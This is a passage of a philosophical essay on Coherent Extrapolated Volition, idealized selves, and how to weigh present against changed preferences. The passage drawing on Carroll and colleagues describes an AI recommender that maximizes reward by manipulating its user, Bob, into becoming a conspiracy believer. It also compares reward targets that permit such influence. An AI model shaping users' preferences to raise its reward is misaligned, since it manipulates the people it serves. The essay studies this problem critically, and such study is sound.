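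Like the calculation with ratings borrowed from parents, the threshold of 1/6 assumes that everyone's points are worth the same. Suppose the changed self's numbers should be doubled to put them on the present self's scale. Changing is then worth 3w + 18(1 − w) = 18 − 15w, and is the better choice whenever w is below 2/3. A woman who gives her two selves equal weight should now change, whereas before the doubling she should have stayed as she was.

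Pettigrew has to fix the zero of the scale as well as the size of the unit, which many group decisions don't require. When the same people vote on every option, adding 3 to all of one voter's scores doesn't affect the result, because every option gains equally. But the changed self exists only if the woman changes, so adding 3 to that self's scores raises the value of changing and leaves staying at 8. The threshold then moves from 1/6 to 4/9. Pettigrew credits R. A. Briggs with first raising the problem of comparing utilities between selves, in 2015.

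He considers several standard ways of comparing different people's utilities and rejects them for selves:

- The zero-one rule gives everyone's worst outcome a 0 and everyone's best outcome a 1. Pettigrew imagines a man called Michael who keeps dreaming up new horrors. Each one becomes his new 0 and pushes up the score of everything else, so he values a lemon ice cream more every time he thinks of a worse torture.
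- John Harsanyi's method relies on empathy. A person asks whether she would rather be herself in one situation or her friend in another. To use it here, she would have to take up the changed self's point of view accurately, which Paul denies that she can do.
- A method from Jacob Ross looks for two things that both parties value equally, such as eating chocolate ice cream and eating vanilla. But the utilities in question belong to complete outcomes, which include everything the person cares about. If she values her career differently after a change, she also values a life with that career and chocolate ice cream differently.

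Pettigrew's own proposal, the matching intervals solution, relies on comparing differences. Suppose the changed self can judge that her opinion of the changed life has risen by as much as a certain promotion would once have added to her life. If her earlier self put the promotion at 6 points, her score for changing rises from 3 to 9. Suppose she also judges that her opinion of staying has fallen by as much as losing a certain friendship would once have taken from her life, and that her earlier self put this loss at 4 points. Her score for staying then falls from 8 to 4. These two scores fix the whole scale, much as the freezing and boiling points of water fix a thermometer's. If she had been writing 18 for changing and 8 for staying, both numbers need to be halved.

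The comparison requires the changed self to remember how strongly she used to care about the promotion and the friendship, and a large change could distort that memory. Pettigrew mentions people who report much the same well-being some time after a calamity as they did before it. One explanation is that they now know how bad things can get, and have stretched the scale they use to rate their well-being without noticing. The woman also has to decide before the changed self exists, so she can only predict what that self would say about the promotion. That is harder than predicting whether she will be satisfied.

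Briggs's alternative gives priority to the preferences a person actually has at some point in her life over those she would have had only if things had gone differently. It doesn't favor her present preferences over her future ones. If she stays as she is, the preferences her idealized self would have had get no priority. This might suit the Russian, who could give the money away before it changed him. It seems much less favorable to CEV, which relies on the preferences of selves who may never exist. But which preferences a person will actually have depends on what she chooses, so she can't use Briggs's distinction alone to decide whether to become someone with other preferences.

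Paul's more basic complaint, which better measurement wouldn't resolve, is that Pettigrew's method treats future selves as third parties. A person balances their interests against her own, as she would her neighbors', whereas Paul's ideal is to grasp their preferences as one's own. Pettigrew accepts that description of his method. In *Choosing for changing selves I*, a blog post about his own long indecision over adopting a child, he says that in such cases he should treat himself as "a corporate entity, a collective".

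Paul's complaint may be less damaging to authorization than to Paul's own ideal of choosing authentically. If a woman's idealized self is like a trustee, she can appoint it for the same reasons she would appoint any trustee, such as competence and a record of looking after other people's interests. But she can't then accept its decisions just because they are really her own, which is much of the appeal of asking an idealized version of herself rather than a wise stranger.

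### "I'll be glad I did it"

Advocates of a change might avoid the weights and scales by citing retrospective endorsement, the approval of people who have already changed. People often reason this way about themselves. Pettigrew describes leaving his sofa, tea and good book on a cold night to go for a run because he will be glad afterwards. Elizabeth Harman, who named this "I'll be glad I did it" reasoning, argued in 2009 that it is only sometimes reasonable.

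Pettigrew adapts one of her examples. Deborah has decided to have a baby but is carrying a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. She ought to wait. But if she doesn't, she will love the child she has and won't wish she had had a different one. She will be glad she didn't wait, but that is a terrible reason for her to become pregnant now.

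Deborah's gladness is weak evidence because she would feel it whether or not she had chosen well. If she waits to have a child, she will love the child she has later and be glad she waited. The runner's gladness is better evidence because a run doesn't give him new values, and he might well come home cold and wish he had stayed in.

Suppose a woman thinks an idealizing change is as likely to be bad for her as good. Suppose also, to use invented numbers, that 95 percent of people approve after a good change and 20 percent after a bad one. Learning that she would approve should then raise her confidence that the change is good from 50 to about 83 percent. But if the process also makes people contented with whatever they have become, so that 90 percent approve even of a bad change, her confidence should rise only to about 51 percent. Surveying more changed people wouldn't help, because the same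 process would have shaped their approval.

Paul and Cass Sunstein raise the same problem for public policy. Sunstein and Richard Thaler had defended nudges, which are changes to how a choice is presented that steer people without removing any option, such as putting the healthy dishes first on a menu. They consider a nudge acceptable if the people it steers end up better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew interprets this as the judgment an idealized version of the person would make afterwards, with plenty of time, all the relevant evidence, unlimited computing power and no irrational habits of thought. A government might nudge a contentedly childless man into adopting, and he might bond with the child and be delighted. The nudge would then pass the test, even though it caused his approval.

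Idealizing the judge doesn't help here, because more evidence and clearer thinking don't undo the father's attachment to his child. It also adds a dispute about which habits of thought are irrational. Someone who pays £140 a month into a pension and refuses to pay £200 may care very little about his retired self. On some theories of rationality this is a mistake that the idealized judge won't share, while on others it is an ordinary preference. Pettigrew would nearly always construct the judge according to the theory the person himself accepts.

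Even if we ask a person both before and after the change, he may endorse a choice that makes his life much worse by his own ratings. Pettigrew describes an unhappy parent who, before adopting, rates parenthood at 128 and childlessness at 120. If he adopts, he will rate parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He prefers parenthood throughout, but adopting takes him from a life he values highly to one he hardly values. If his present self gets three-quarters of the weight, parenthood scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99, while staying childless scores 120. By Pettigrew's method, he shouldn't adopt.

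A later self's disapproval can mislead too. In Pettigrew's book, Cheragh is thinking of writing a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so far that she would regret having written it, but if she doesn't write it, she will keep her old standards and regret not writing it. Idealizing changes are meant to raise people's standards, so an idealized self might be dissatisfied with a life that was going very well by any earlier standard.

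A nudge passes Pettigrew's replacement test if the weighted totals favor it both before and after it happens. The test gets the unhappy parent right, but it can be surprisingly permissive. In Pettigrew's example of the happy father, the man first rates childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, and after adopting he rates parenthood at 128. With the same weights as before, parenthood totals 38 and wins easily. It would still win if he gave his present self 95 percent of the weight. The test therefore doesn't escape the problem of manufactured approval, because it counts the changed self's enthusiasm in full, whatever produced it, and enough enthusiasm outweighs almost any reluctance.

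Pettigrew sets limits on who may do the nudging. A government would need strong evidence of the weights the man uses, or would use if he thought about it, and such evidence is hard to get. Pettigrew thinks it is wrong to push him into parenthood if he hasn't settled his weights and would have settled them in favor of staying childless, even though he will endorse his new values on reflection. Pettigrew's reason is that governments, and perhaps any actor with great power over a person's life, shouldn't shape what people want. An AI able to carry out CEV would have more power than any government.

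### When a machine can change what its user wants

Micah Carroll and colleagues, in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, translate the problem into the mathematics used to train AI systems. In the usual setup, a single fixed reward function scores everything a system does. In theirs, the person's state of mind θ can change, each θ has its own reward function, and the system's actions affect which θ comes next. They call a situation normatively ambiguous when no way of acting is best according to the reward functions of every θ the person could reach.

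Their first example is Bob, whose AI system can show him conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants never to see them, even if he later becomes a believer, but as a believer he would always want to see them. The original Bob scores the first exposure at minus 100 points, and the believer scores each later one at plus 100. Over three or more steps, a system that adds up Bob's reactions as they occur gets the highest total by converting him.

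Siding with the original person can also harm people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek has always wanted to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there after he has come to hate it. They compare eight targets that a designer might choose.

| Target | Whose preferences count | What it permits |
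|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Converting Bob, since his later approval repays his early dislike |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Almost any influence that leaves the person approving |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locking in old preferences, or keeping Derek at his poetry |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Influence that those preferences favor, but no help in improving on them |
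| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with the AI barred from altering their course | Very little, and often only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, with no looking ahead | Influence that pays off at once, such as clickbait |
| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | Whatever that set favors, including moving the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | Every set the person could come to have | Only what each set rates at least as highly as inaction |

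They list CEV as an example of a privileged reward. They don't object to such a target if the designer picks a good one, but somebody has to decide which preferences are correct, and that can't be determined from their mathematics. They point out that the same numbers can describe different situations. If the system were giving Bob lessons that he dreaded at first and later treasured, many people would want it to continue. Their analysis also covers only states of mind that a person can reach, and they note that these may not include the ones people aspire to.

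ParetoUD, one of Carroll and colleagues' proposals, looks like the natural choice for someone who distrusts both selves. The system may act only if every reward function the person could come to have rates the result at least as highly as doing nothing, and it may not pass up an improvement that all of them would accept. This avoids comparing one self's scores with another's. For the woman in the invented case, it rules out the change however the selves are weighted, since her present self scores the change 3 and staying 8. Carroll and colleagues concede that ParetoUD will often rule out everything except inaction. It can also require action when it shouldn't. Pettigrew's unhappy parent prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so ParetoUD would require the system to bring about the adoption if it could. Because the rule doesn't compare selves, it takes no account of the fall in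 his life's score from 128 to 12.

A target that holds people to their past preferences causes problems that only show up over time. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, models a population in which everyone has an assistant that keeps a running average of its user's values and draws the user back towards it. When conditions change, the users are slow to adapt, and they go on trusting their assistants because they still agree with them. The paper concludes that assistants should adapt along with their users. But the model gives each group a best set of values for its circumstances and measures how well people do by how close their values are to that set. The Russian and his older self disagree about which values are best, so applying the model to them means assuming an answer to the question they disagree about.

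### An unsettled present self

All these methods start from the present self's preferences and assume that she can write down her 8 and her 3. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, tested how steady such preferences are. They asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight respects, including years of life to gain, number of dependent children, time on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 such choices per session, in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the order and layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognize them.

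Of 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and the analysis covers the 404 who completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answer to a repeated question between 6 and 20 percent of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favored one patient and much less consistent when the features were evenly split. People who took longer over the repeated questions were slightly less consistent, even after adjusting for how hard they found the questions. The extra time was only a few seconds, far less than the decades of reflection that CEV imagines, but the result does not support the idea that more thought brings people to a settled answer.

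The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's choices in each session. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). They then trained AI models to predict the choices. The error rate was 5 to 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both, depending on the type of AI model. Predictions for the unsteady group also tended to get worse over time.

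Nobody in the study had been through anything transformative. The participants were laypeople answering hypothetical questions a few days apart, and fewer than a third of the original group completed enough sessions to be counted. Still, small shifts in ratings can matter a great deal. If the woman in the invented case rated staying a 7 one day instead of an 8, and her later self agreed, the threshold for changing would double from 1/6 to 1/3.

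Some of the changes may have been improvements. The steadier participants came to rely more heavily on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest that these participants may have been tired and looking for shortcuts, or may have been working out what they really thought. An AI should ignore the change in the first case and follow it in the second. But the choices look the same either way, so an AI that extrapolated someone's values from her choices alone could treat fatigue as moral growth. The researchers want future studies to ask people for their reasons as well.

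## Could a fully informed self compare lives that only different people can appreciate?

A woman considering one idealizing change has two selves to satisfy, but an ideal advisor has to compare every life her actual counterpart could lead and judge which would be best. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, called this approach to a person's good "unworkable", and Connie Rosati published further objections a year later. Both were arguing against theories of what is good for someone, but a machine that works out what a person would want if she knew more seems to have to make the same comparison, so their objections may also apply to CEV.

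### An advisor who forgets

A person who mistakes a glass of bleach for a drink needs only one fact to correct the mistake. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, reconstructs how advocates of full information came to require much more. A person must also know his other options and be able to understand the information. Even if he reads everything about two films, he has to see them to know how they affect him. If he is choosing between lives, the theory therefore has to be based on what he would want after experiencing every life open to him.

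John Stuart Mill had set a similar requirement when he held that only people acquainted with two pleasures are competent to rank them. This requirement is easy to meet for small things. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) gives the example of someone who would love the taste of pineapple and can learn something about what is good for him by trying some. According to the 1994 argument, the requirement is much harder to meet for whole lives, because a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, and living one life can leave her unable to live another without bias.

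A woman could spend her life on the remote farm where she grew up, or leave at eighteen and become a concert pianist. Her fully informed self might try the pianist's life first and then the farm. But she would learn what the farm is like for someone who misses the piano, when she needs to know what it is like for someone who never had one. Reversing the order would cause the same problem with the pianist's life, because she would come to it remembering a lifetime on the farm.

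Sobel thought amnesia was the most plausible remedy. The advisor lives each life in turn, forgetting it before she starts the next. After the last one, she regains her memories of them all and gives her advice.

### When the memories return

A fully informed self's advice may depend on when someone asks for it. People's outlooks change over time, and full information wouldn't necessarily stop this, so a person has a series of idealized selves, who may disagree. Muehlhauser and Williamson, who summarize four of Sobel's objections in their essay on CEV, call this one "too many voices". They consider three responses. Picking the idealized self of one moment seems arbitrary, combining the selves requires a rule for trading off their wishes, and claiming that the selves would all agree requires an argument.

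A defender could also say that some lives have no definite ranking. The word "bald" is vague, so a definition that sorted every head into bald or not bald would be a bad one. Similarly, if some of the woman's idealized selves favor the farm and others the concert halls, perhaps neither life is better for her. This is plausible when the selves have only slight preferences, but when they disagree strongly, she would get no answer to the question on which she most wanted advice.

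The amnesia creates another problem. When the memories return, the advisor remembers the farm as one of perhaps thousands of lives, but she lived it as the only one. Sobel argues that the two experiences may be so different that she can no longer judge what the life was worth. The contentment of someone who had never seen a city may look like ignorance to someone who remembers living in fifty. She remembers being content, but she still has to decide how much that kind of contentment is worth compared with the excitement of a first concert. The farmer and the pianist would have decided this differently. The advisor remembers both answers and has no neutral way to choose between them.

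The fully informed advisor might also go mad. Stipulating that she stays sane may not help, because her wishes matter only if she is a version of the woman she advises. If everyone sufficiently like that woman would go mad, a sane advisor would have to be someone else. Some critics think this objection treats an idealized mind too much like an ordinary one, and a defender can imagine an advisor with whatever strength of mind the job requires. But Sobel also argues more generally that the limits idealization removes help shape how people value things. The more of these limits it removes, the less obvious it is that the advisor's wishes are evidence about the woman.

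Even a sane advisor might give terrible advice. After experiencing so many better lives, she could conclude that her ordinary counterpart would be better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson compare her to someone considering her own life after an accident that caused severe mental damage, who might be unable to judge that life fairly because she would keep comparing it with the one she had lost. Her life could still be worth living, even if it fell far short of the earlier one.

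CEV can tolerate some errors like these because it is a way of finding out what people value, not a definition of their good. People choose sensibly between two flavors of ice cream even though nobody compares them perfectly. But the distortions Sobel describes are likely to be worst for lives very unlike the advisor's own, and an advisor with the knowledge CEV calls for would lead a life very unlike anyone's today.

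### Advice from someone with other feelings

Rosati first argues that even if the advisor could do all this, the woman might still have no reason to care what the advisor wants. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, describes a person who freely points out her friends' faults and failures. Her advisor needs empathy to grasp how uncomfortable this makes them, and an empathetic advisor will presumably want her to stop. But if the person herself lacks empathy, the advisor's wish may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order black bottom pie just because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her would want her to.

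The argument depends on internalism about a person's good, the view that nothing can be good for someone unless it connects with what she cares about or could care about. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, explains that the view is attractive because without this connection it would be hard to say why a person should take any interest in her own good. Rosati wants the connection to hold for the actual person. A person who learns that she would want something under ideal conditions should feel some pull towards it now, even if the thing itself doesn't appeal to her.

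Shemmer notes that Rosati herself is unsure how much this argument proves. Rosati allows that an advisor can have authority over someone quite unlike the advisor, if the advisor's standpoint addresses the concerns that made that person want a wider view. The woman who reached for the glass of bleach would easily accept correction on these terms, but the faultfinder may not if all she wanted from more information was a more accurate list of her friends' faults.

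Sarch (2010) rejects internalism and argues that none of Rosati's five arguments for it succeeds. If Sarch is right, empathy could be good for the faultfinder even if she were incapable of caring about it. That would help a theory of well-being, but it would do much less to show that she can authorize an idealized self. Someone can be right about what is good for her without having her authorization, as a doctor can be right about the best treatment for a patient who has not agreed to it.

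Rosati objected that full-information theories identify a person with her current motivations, so they can't properly address what kind of person she should be, because her ideals may conflict with those motivations. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies that her ideals are among those motivations. The faultfinder may lack empathy and still believe that a good friend would have some. Her advisor's wishes would then connect with something she already cares about, just as a less hateful Fred would be acting on a principle that the actual Fred already holds.

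Beaulieu also argues that full information changes the advisor for the better, so the advisor's judgments keep their authority. This claim is harder to accept. According to Shemmer, Rosati worries that full information would alter a personality in so many ways that nobody could be sure it had introduced no repugnant traits. We can call the changes beneficial only if we judge the advisor's character by a standard that doesn't come from the advisor. The woman's ideals could provide that standard, but only for the traits they cover, and they may have little bearing on what remembering thousands of lives would do to her.

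### Turning wishes into advice

Shemmer finds a gap in Railton's account of the advisor that remains even if internalism is false. On this account, what matters is what the advisor wants her actual self to want, which may differ from what she wants for herself. She may love fine wine but see that it would be wasted on her actual self, whose palate is untrained. So she has to adjust her desires to suit her actual self, and the theory gives no standard for doing so. Without one, her desires might not aim at her actual self's good, just as a man who wants his neighbor to clean their shared path more often is mostly thinking of himself. An advisor who wanted leisure for herself and hard work for her actual self might simply enjoy seeing her suffer.

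Requiring the advisor to be benevolent would make the theory circular, because a benevolent person wants what is good for someone else, and the theory was meant to explain what "good for" means. CEV doesn't offer a definition, but Yudkowsky's comment on Muehlhauser and Williamson's essay suggests that it can't take benevolence for granted either. Programmers need instructions that a machine could at least approximately carry out, and he compares vague instructions about goodness to telling a chess program to make good moves.

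Shemmer instead suggests a minimal requirement of autonomy. The advisor should not give advice that the woman couldn't reasonably accept even in principle. She doesn't have to follow the reasoning herself, as long as someone she reasonably trusts could see the justification. Shemmer says advice that fails this requirement becomes an imposition. He gives the example of a fully informed self who has had a religious conversion that the evidence permitted but didn't require. The convert would like his actual self to convert too, but it would be unreasonable for his actual self to do so merely because the convert wants him to.

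Shemmer thinks that this makes the advisor theory coherent, but that the resulting notion falls short of what people ordinarily mean by well-being. It may be more useful as a condition on authorization. It lets a person accept verdicts she cannot understand, as patients often do, and refuse a verdict that depends on a change of heart nobody could justify to her or to anyone she trusts. An advisor who came to prefer the concert halls merely because living as a pianist had given her a pianist's values would be in the same position as the convert.

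### An advisor who could be anyone

Rosati's second argument is that the idea of a fully informed advisor makes no sense. As Norlin explains it, choosing between lives differs from choosing between licorice and peach ice cream, because the flavor a person picks doesn't affect her later tastes. Someone choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of "resolute obtuseness" is deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate either life fully, she must already be a certain sort of person. An advisor who could appreciate both would have to be so changeable that she had no personality of her own on which to base a preference.

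Norlin points out that Rosati hasn't proved such an advisor impossible, only that trying to imagine one leads to "vexing problems". A good actor can play a saint on Monday and a bully on Tuesday, and still have opinions about which of them to be. Rosati could answer that the actor understands both through her own character, which will limit her understanding of one or the other. The advisor faces the same trade-off. She can fully appreciate every life only by giving up the woman's character, and then her preferences no longer come from the woman.

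Some defenders would avoid the trade-off by denying that the advisor has to appreciate lives from the inside. They think she can judge a life from facts about it, including facts about how it feels to the person living it, which would make the amnesia unnecessary. Dougherty and colleagues similarly argue that people can learn what an experience is worth to someone without knowing what it is like. But the advisor would still need values to judge the facts by, and the saint and the bully could agree on all the facts and draw opposite conclusions.

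Norlin also notes that Rosati's arguments don't apply to any theory that requires less of the advisor. He compares theories of this general kind to a standard account of color, on which a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. Similarly, something is good for a person if it would look good to her under the right conditions, which could require only that she know all she is *capable* of knowing, rather than everything about her options. The advisor would then never have to become someone else, and Norlin thinks Rosati might accept the result. Rosati herself writes of "ordinary optimal conditions", in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available to her.

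Loeb identifies a drawback of one such limit. If only the science of a person's own day counts, what is good for her depends on when she lives. Smoking might have been good for a woman who enjoyed it in 1900 and bad for her granddaughter, although it damaged their lungs in the same way. Norlin's limit is looser, because people are capable of knowing a great deal that nobody has yet discovered. But a person may have to change more to reach a looser limit.

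CEV can't easily adopt a tight limit. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later statement of the proposal, sets the standard at knowing everything the AI knows and thinking as fast as it does, which no ordinary person can do. A more modest version could stop at what people could learn while remaining recognizably themselves, but it would be less likely to find the kind of blind spot that Americans had in 1800. Finding such blind spots was one of Yudkowsky's reasons for proposing CEV.

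### A parliament of selves

Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest dividing the advisor's work among many people. In a model inspired by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a machine simulates several versions of a person, extrapolated from different times in her life and along different paths of development. Some sit in a parliament, where they vote on choices and trade with one another. The woman from the farm could be represented by versions who had stayed there and versions who had become pianists.

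No member of the parliament has to live more than one life, so no member needs amnesia. Sobel's objections about returning memories and madness were aimed at the amnesia, so Muehlhauser and Williamson think the parliament avoids them. Voting and trading also turn the members' many voices into a single decision. Muehlhauser and Williamson therefore claim that the parliament avoids three of the four objections, at least as a way of finding out what someone values. They would consider themselves better informed about their own values if they knew how their own parliaments had decided.

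Yudkowsky was less worried about the voices. He says in his comment that his original CEV paper had already proposed evaluating a spread of possibilities, and he calls Bostrom's parliament the best model so far. In his view, there can't be too many voices, "just the number of voices you can manage to model on available ..."

Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that the parliament has weaknesses. If a person can evaluate some lives only by living them, no member can compare her own life with all the others. The pianist and the farmer each know what their own work is worth to them, but they may overrate or underrate parts of their lives because they have nothing to compare them with. This might be fatal to a definition of a person's good, but they say that whether it is fatal to CEV depends on whether the members together know enough to produce a good result. Selecting the members is also difficult.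 If most of the lives open to someone would drive her insane, choosing members at random could lead to "a vote by the mad". And if the simulations are accurate enough, they might be people to whom their makers have obligations.

One reader of the essay doubted that the members would act in the interest of the person they came from. They might keep debating as long as possible, since they exist only while the parliament sits. Or each might argue for the life that would make the woman most like that member. Even an unselfish pianist could do this, because by her standards a life with the piano is better.

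### Better off dead

Muehlhauser and Williamson concede that Sobel's remaining objection keeps its force against the parliament. Members who have led extraordinary lives may still look down on an ordinary one. (They don't want to rule out the verdict altogether, because death may sometimes be the better outcome for a person.)

Yudkowsky thinks the trouble comes from a known quirk: people judge outcomes as gains or losses from where they now stand, and losses typically hurt about 2 to 2.5 times as much as equal gains please. Experimenters can exploit this to make people's preferences circular. A machine that derives a consistent set of values from a person has to remove the quirk anyway, by turning judgments about gains and losses into judgments about outcomes. It can then give the idealized version an accurate model of the actual person, including how she would feel about changes in her life.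 The idealized version would no longer see the woman's life as an enormous loss, and would recognize that improvements an advisor might find trivial could bring her great joy.

The mistake is to measure the woman's life from the advisor's position and death from somewhere else. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the advisor's life is worth 100, the woman's is worth 40 and death is worth 0. Compared with her own life, the advisor sees the woman's as a loss of 60, or −120 if losses count double. If she leaves death at 0, death looks better. But measured from the same position, death is a loss of 100, or −200 when doubled, so she would want the woman to live. Doubling the losses doesn't cause the terrible advice, since −60 is also less than 0. Judging both as outcomes also favors the woman's life, at 40 against 0 for death.

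Yudkowsky's correction answers Sobel's version of the case, in which the advisor's verdict comes from the contrast between the two lives. It doesn't help if the advisor has come to value the outcomes themselves differently. She might now think the woman's pleasures are worthless and rate the woman's life at −10 on any consistent scale. The correction would not change that judgment, and the woman would have to decide whether it was an insight or a by-product of the advisor having become so unlike her.

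Another reader of the essay suggested, more cheerfully, that an advisor with such a marvelous life should recommend raising the woman to the same level, since whatever process produced the advisor could also work on her. That would be better than killing her, but the advisor would be proposing to change the woman when she had only asked for advice, and she would need to authorize the change separately.

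### What the voting rule decides

A philosopher writing in 2022 argued that idealized selves disagree more than most defenders of idealization assume. Idealization removes options that rest on mistakes, such as drinking bleach, but it also adds many options that a person has never considered and would love if she tried them. In one example, a woman called Greenie wants health, happiness, interesting work and close relationships, and very strongly wants to protect the environment. Idealizing her could produce several coherent versions, including a conservationist, a marine biologist, a green-tech investment banker, and even an eco-terrorist who finds purpose and friendship in blowing up power stations. The terrorist despises the comfortable conservationist, who is horrified by her, even though both started from the same desires and neither need be misinformed.

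Suppose that Greenie's parliament has nine members, who rank three careers as follows. (The numbers are invented.)

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sabotage | Conservation | Banking |
| 3 | Conservation | Banking | Sabotage |
| 2 | Banking | Conservation | Sabotage |

If each member votes for her first choice, sabotage wins with four votes, although five of the nine put it last. Under the Borda count, which gives two points for a first choice and one for a second, conservation wins with 12 points, against 8 for sabotage and 7 for banking. But if the machine had happened to simulate nine saboteurs instead of four, along with the same five others, sabotage would win the Borda count too, by 18 points to conservation's 17, even though nothing about the careers or Greenie's present values would have changed. Yudkowsky suggests modeling more voices,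 but that doesn't determine how many of them should be saboteurs.

Trading votes might improve matters. A member who cares a great deal about where Greenie lives and little about Greenie's career could give up her vote on the career in exchange for support on the location. Strong preferences would then count for more, without a common scale for comparing the selves' utilities. But what a member can get in a trade depends on how many votes she starts with and who the other members are. Whoever chooses the voting rule and the members before the parliament meets is therefore in effect making the comparison that no single advisor could make.

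That may still be some progress. A person can understand a voting rule without knowing what it is like to be a saboteur, and she might accept one because it seems fair. She can also do without a rule by asking the machine to act only where the members agree. CEV has a similar condition for humanity as a whole. Arbital's example is that almost nobody, after extrapolation, would want to be turned into paperclips, while people might still disagree about pizza toppings. Where people agree like this, most of the comparisons that troubled Sobel are unnecessary. Greenie's nine members would agree to protect the environment, but that would not help her decide whether to work for a bank or blow one up.

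### Choosing a trustee

The philosopher who described Greenie expects that some voting procedure could always produce an answer, and that it might well favor her more moderate selves. But Greenie may have no motive to obey it. She couldn't work out the result for herself, and members of the parliament might back the same action for contradictory reasons. She could learn that conservation had won and rationally not care. This is close to Rosati's first argument, with a parliament in place of the advisor.

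One could also side with the idealized self who is most like Greenie now, which would make the result less alien to her. But people consult idealized selves because their present desires are often confused or mistaken, so closeness to those desires is an odd reason to favor one self over another. Several idealized selves might also be equally close to her, depending on whether one counts the values they share with her or weighs those values by strength or by how long she has held them.

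The proposed answer is that Greenie should do what the idealized self she would choose to be, if she were aware of all of them, would want her to do. Like a trustee, this self can use its own judgment about her interests instead of just carrying out her present wishes, but it has authority because she would have picked it. Her own ignorance and inconsistency don't disqualify her from picking, because every candidate is already fully informed and coherent. She also doesn't have to pick someone familiar. If she considered the eco-terrorist, she might suddenly feel that this was what she had been looking for all along.

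The scheme is attractive because it leaves her free to choose, though that last possibility won't reassure the people around her. But that freedom makes it unclear whether she can ever go wrong. If she chose the biologist and then lived as the banker would advise, she would still be following a fully informed self. Her choice, however, changes her starting point. Her later idealized selves take account of her commitment to the biologist and what she has already put into that life, so the banker she turned down may no longer be among them. An idealized self that still recommended banking would have to do so despite both.

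As a model of authorization, trusteeship has one clear advantage over a parliament because the present person makes the final decision. But Greenie never makes the choice that gives the trustee its authority. To make it, she would have to be aware of all her possible idealized selves, which is impossible by the proposal's own account. Even that awareness may not be enough. If she can evaluate some lives only by living them, she can't tell from a description whether she would rather be the biologist or the terrorist. Sobel had the advisor experience every life to solve that problem, but Greenie faces it again when she tries to choose an advisor.

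People do make rougher choices of this kind. They pick role models, or turn down a powerful job because they dislike the person they would have to become to succeed in it. Greenie could likewise choose a trustee based on what she knows now, and that would at least be a choice she had actually made. But she might choose differently if she could consider all her idealized selves, and on the trusteeship proposal only that hypothetical choice determines what she should do.

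## Does the problem remain if a machine only predicts the changed self?

Greenie couldn't choose among her idealized selves because she would first have had to know them all. CEV seems to avoid this problem, because a machine would predict what she would want and she could go on living as before. Paul wrote about people who are about to change, so her argument may not apply to people whose changed selves exist only as predictions.

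### What a good predictor would know

This reply works best against the claim that a person can't know what a change is worth to her. Paul concedes that a woman's perfect duplicate could tell her what value to put on having a child. A sufficiently accurate model of her could provide the same information, much as a doctor can measure blood pressure that a patient can't feel. The lack of idealized people to survey would also matter less, because the machine would infer the answer from how the woman's mind works.

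The model may be hard to build without changing somebody. Yudkowsky wants it to be abstract, because a simulation detailed enough to be a person would create the people whose creation the machine was only supposed to evaluate. An abstract model would have to predict conscious experiences without having any. Yudkowsky admits that he has no good idea how to do this, and compares it to modeling things getting wet without modeling any water. If it can't be done, the machine would have to run something very like the changed woman, so someone would go through the transformation even though the original woman stayed the same.

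Even a perfect predictor has to be told which version of a person to predict. An accurate model of the woman who reaches for the bleach predicts that she will drink it. To give her water, the machine has to alter the model, and its designers have to specify how. Once they have, there is a fact about what the altered model would choose, and the machine's prediction can be right or wrong. But the machine could predict equally well what she would want after ten years of studying philosophy and what she would want after ten years in a cult, and that accuracy gives her no reason to follow one prediction rather than the other.

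### Finding out what someone values

Muehlhauser and Williamson defend CEV on the grounds that it only has to help an early AI learn enough about what people value to work out what kind of superintelligence to create. It doesn't have to define what is good for a person. It can therefore be useful despite small errors, like a thermometer that reads half a degree too high, whereas a definition of temperature would be a bad one if it gave the wrong result in even one case.

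One reader of their essay went further, suggesting that if CEV is an approximation, the machine might not model enhanced people at all, so it would hardly matter whether such people would go mad or despise ordinary lives. That is a fair answer to some of Sobel's 1994 objections, but an approximation has to approximate something. Yudkowsky's comparison is with chess, where unlimited computing power would allow perfect play because the rules define which positions are wins. Programmers can then judge a weaker program by how close it comes to perfect play. CEV needs a similar definition of success so that programmers can judge an approximation of it.

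Perhaps what is valuable to a person doesn't depend on what her idealized self wants. Extrapolation is then a way to discover what is valuable to her, and we would like evidence that it works. We can test it on easy cases such as the bleach, where we already know the answer. But a method that works on easy cases may fail for beings who have thought for a thousand years, and we have no known answers to test it against there.

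Alternatively, what is valuable to her may be, by definition, whatever her idealized self would want. In that case the machine is estimating what is valuable under that definition, and the objections to the definition still apply. Muehlhauser and Williamson give a good reason to tolerate small errors in CEV, but people who disagree about what it should measure will also disagree about which errors are small.

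### A watch and an ice cream test

The philosopher David Enoch turned this difficulty into a general challenge in 2005. His example, which Sobel quotes, is a person who looks at her watch to learn the time. She can make the watch more reliable by charging the battery or having the mechanism cleaned. These improvements make sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, a dying battery could never make the watch wrong.

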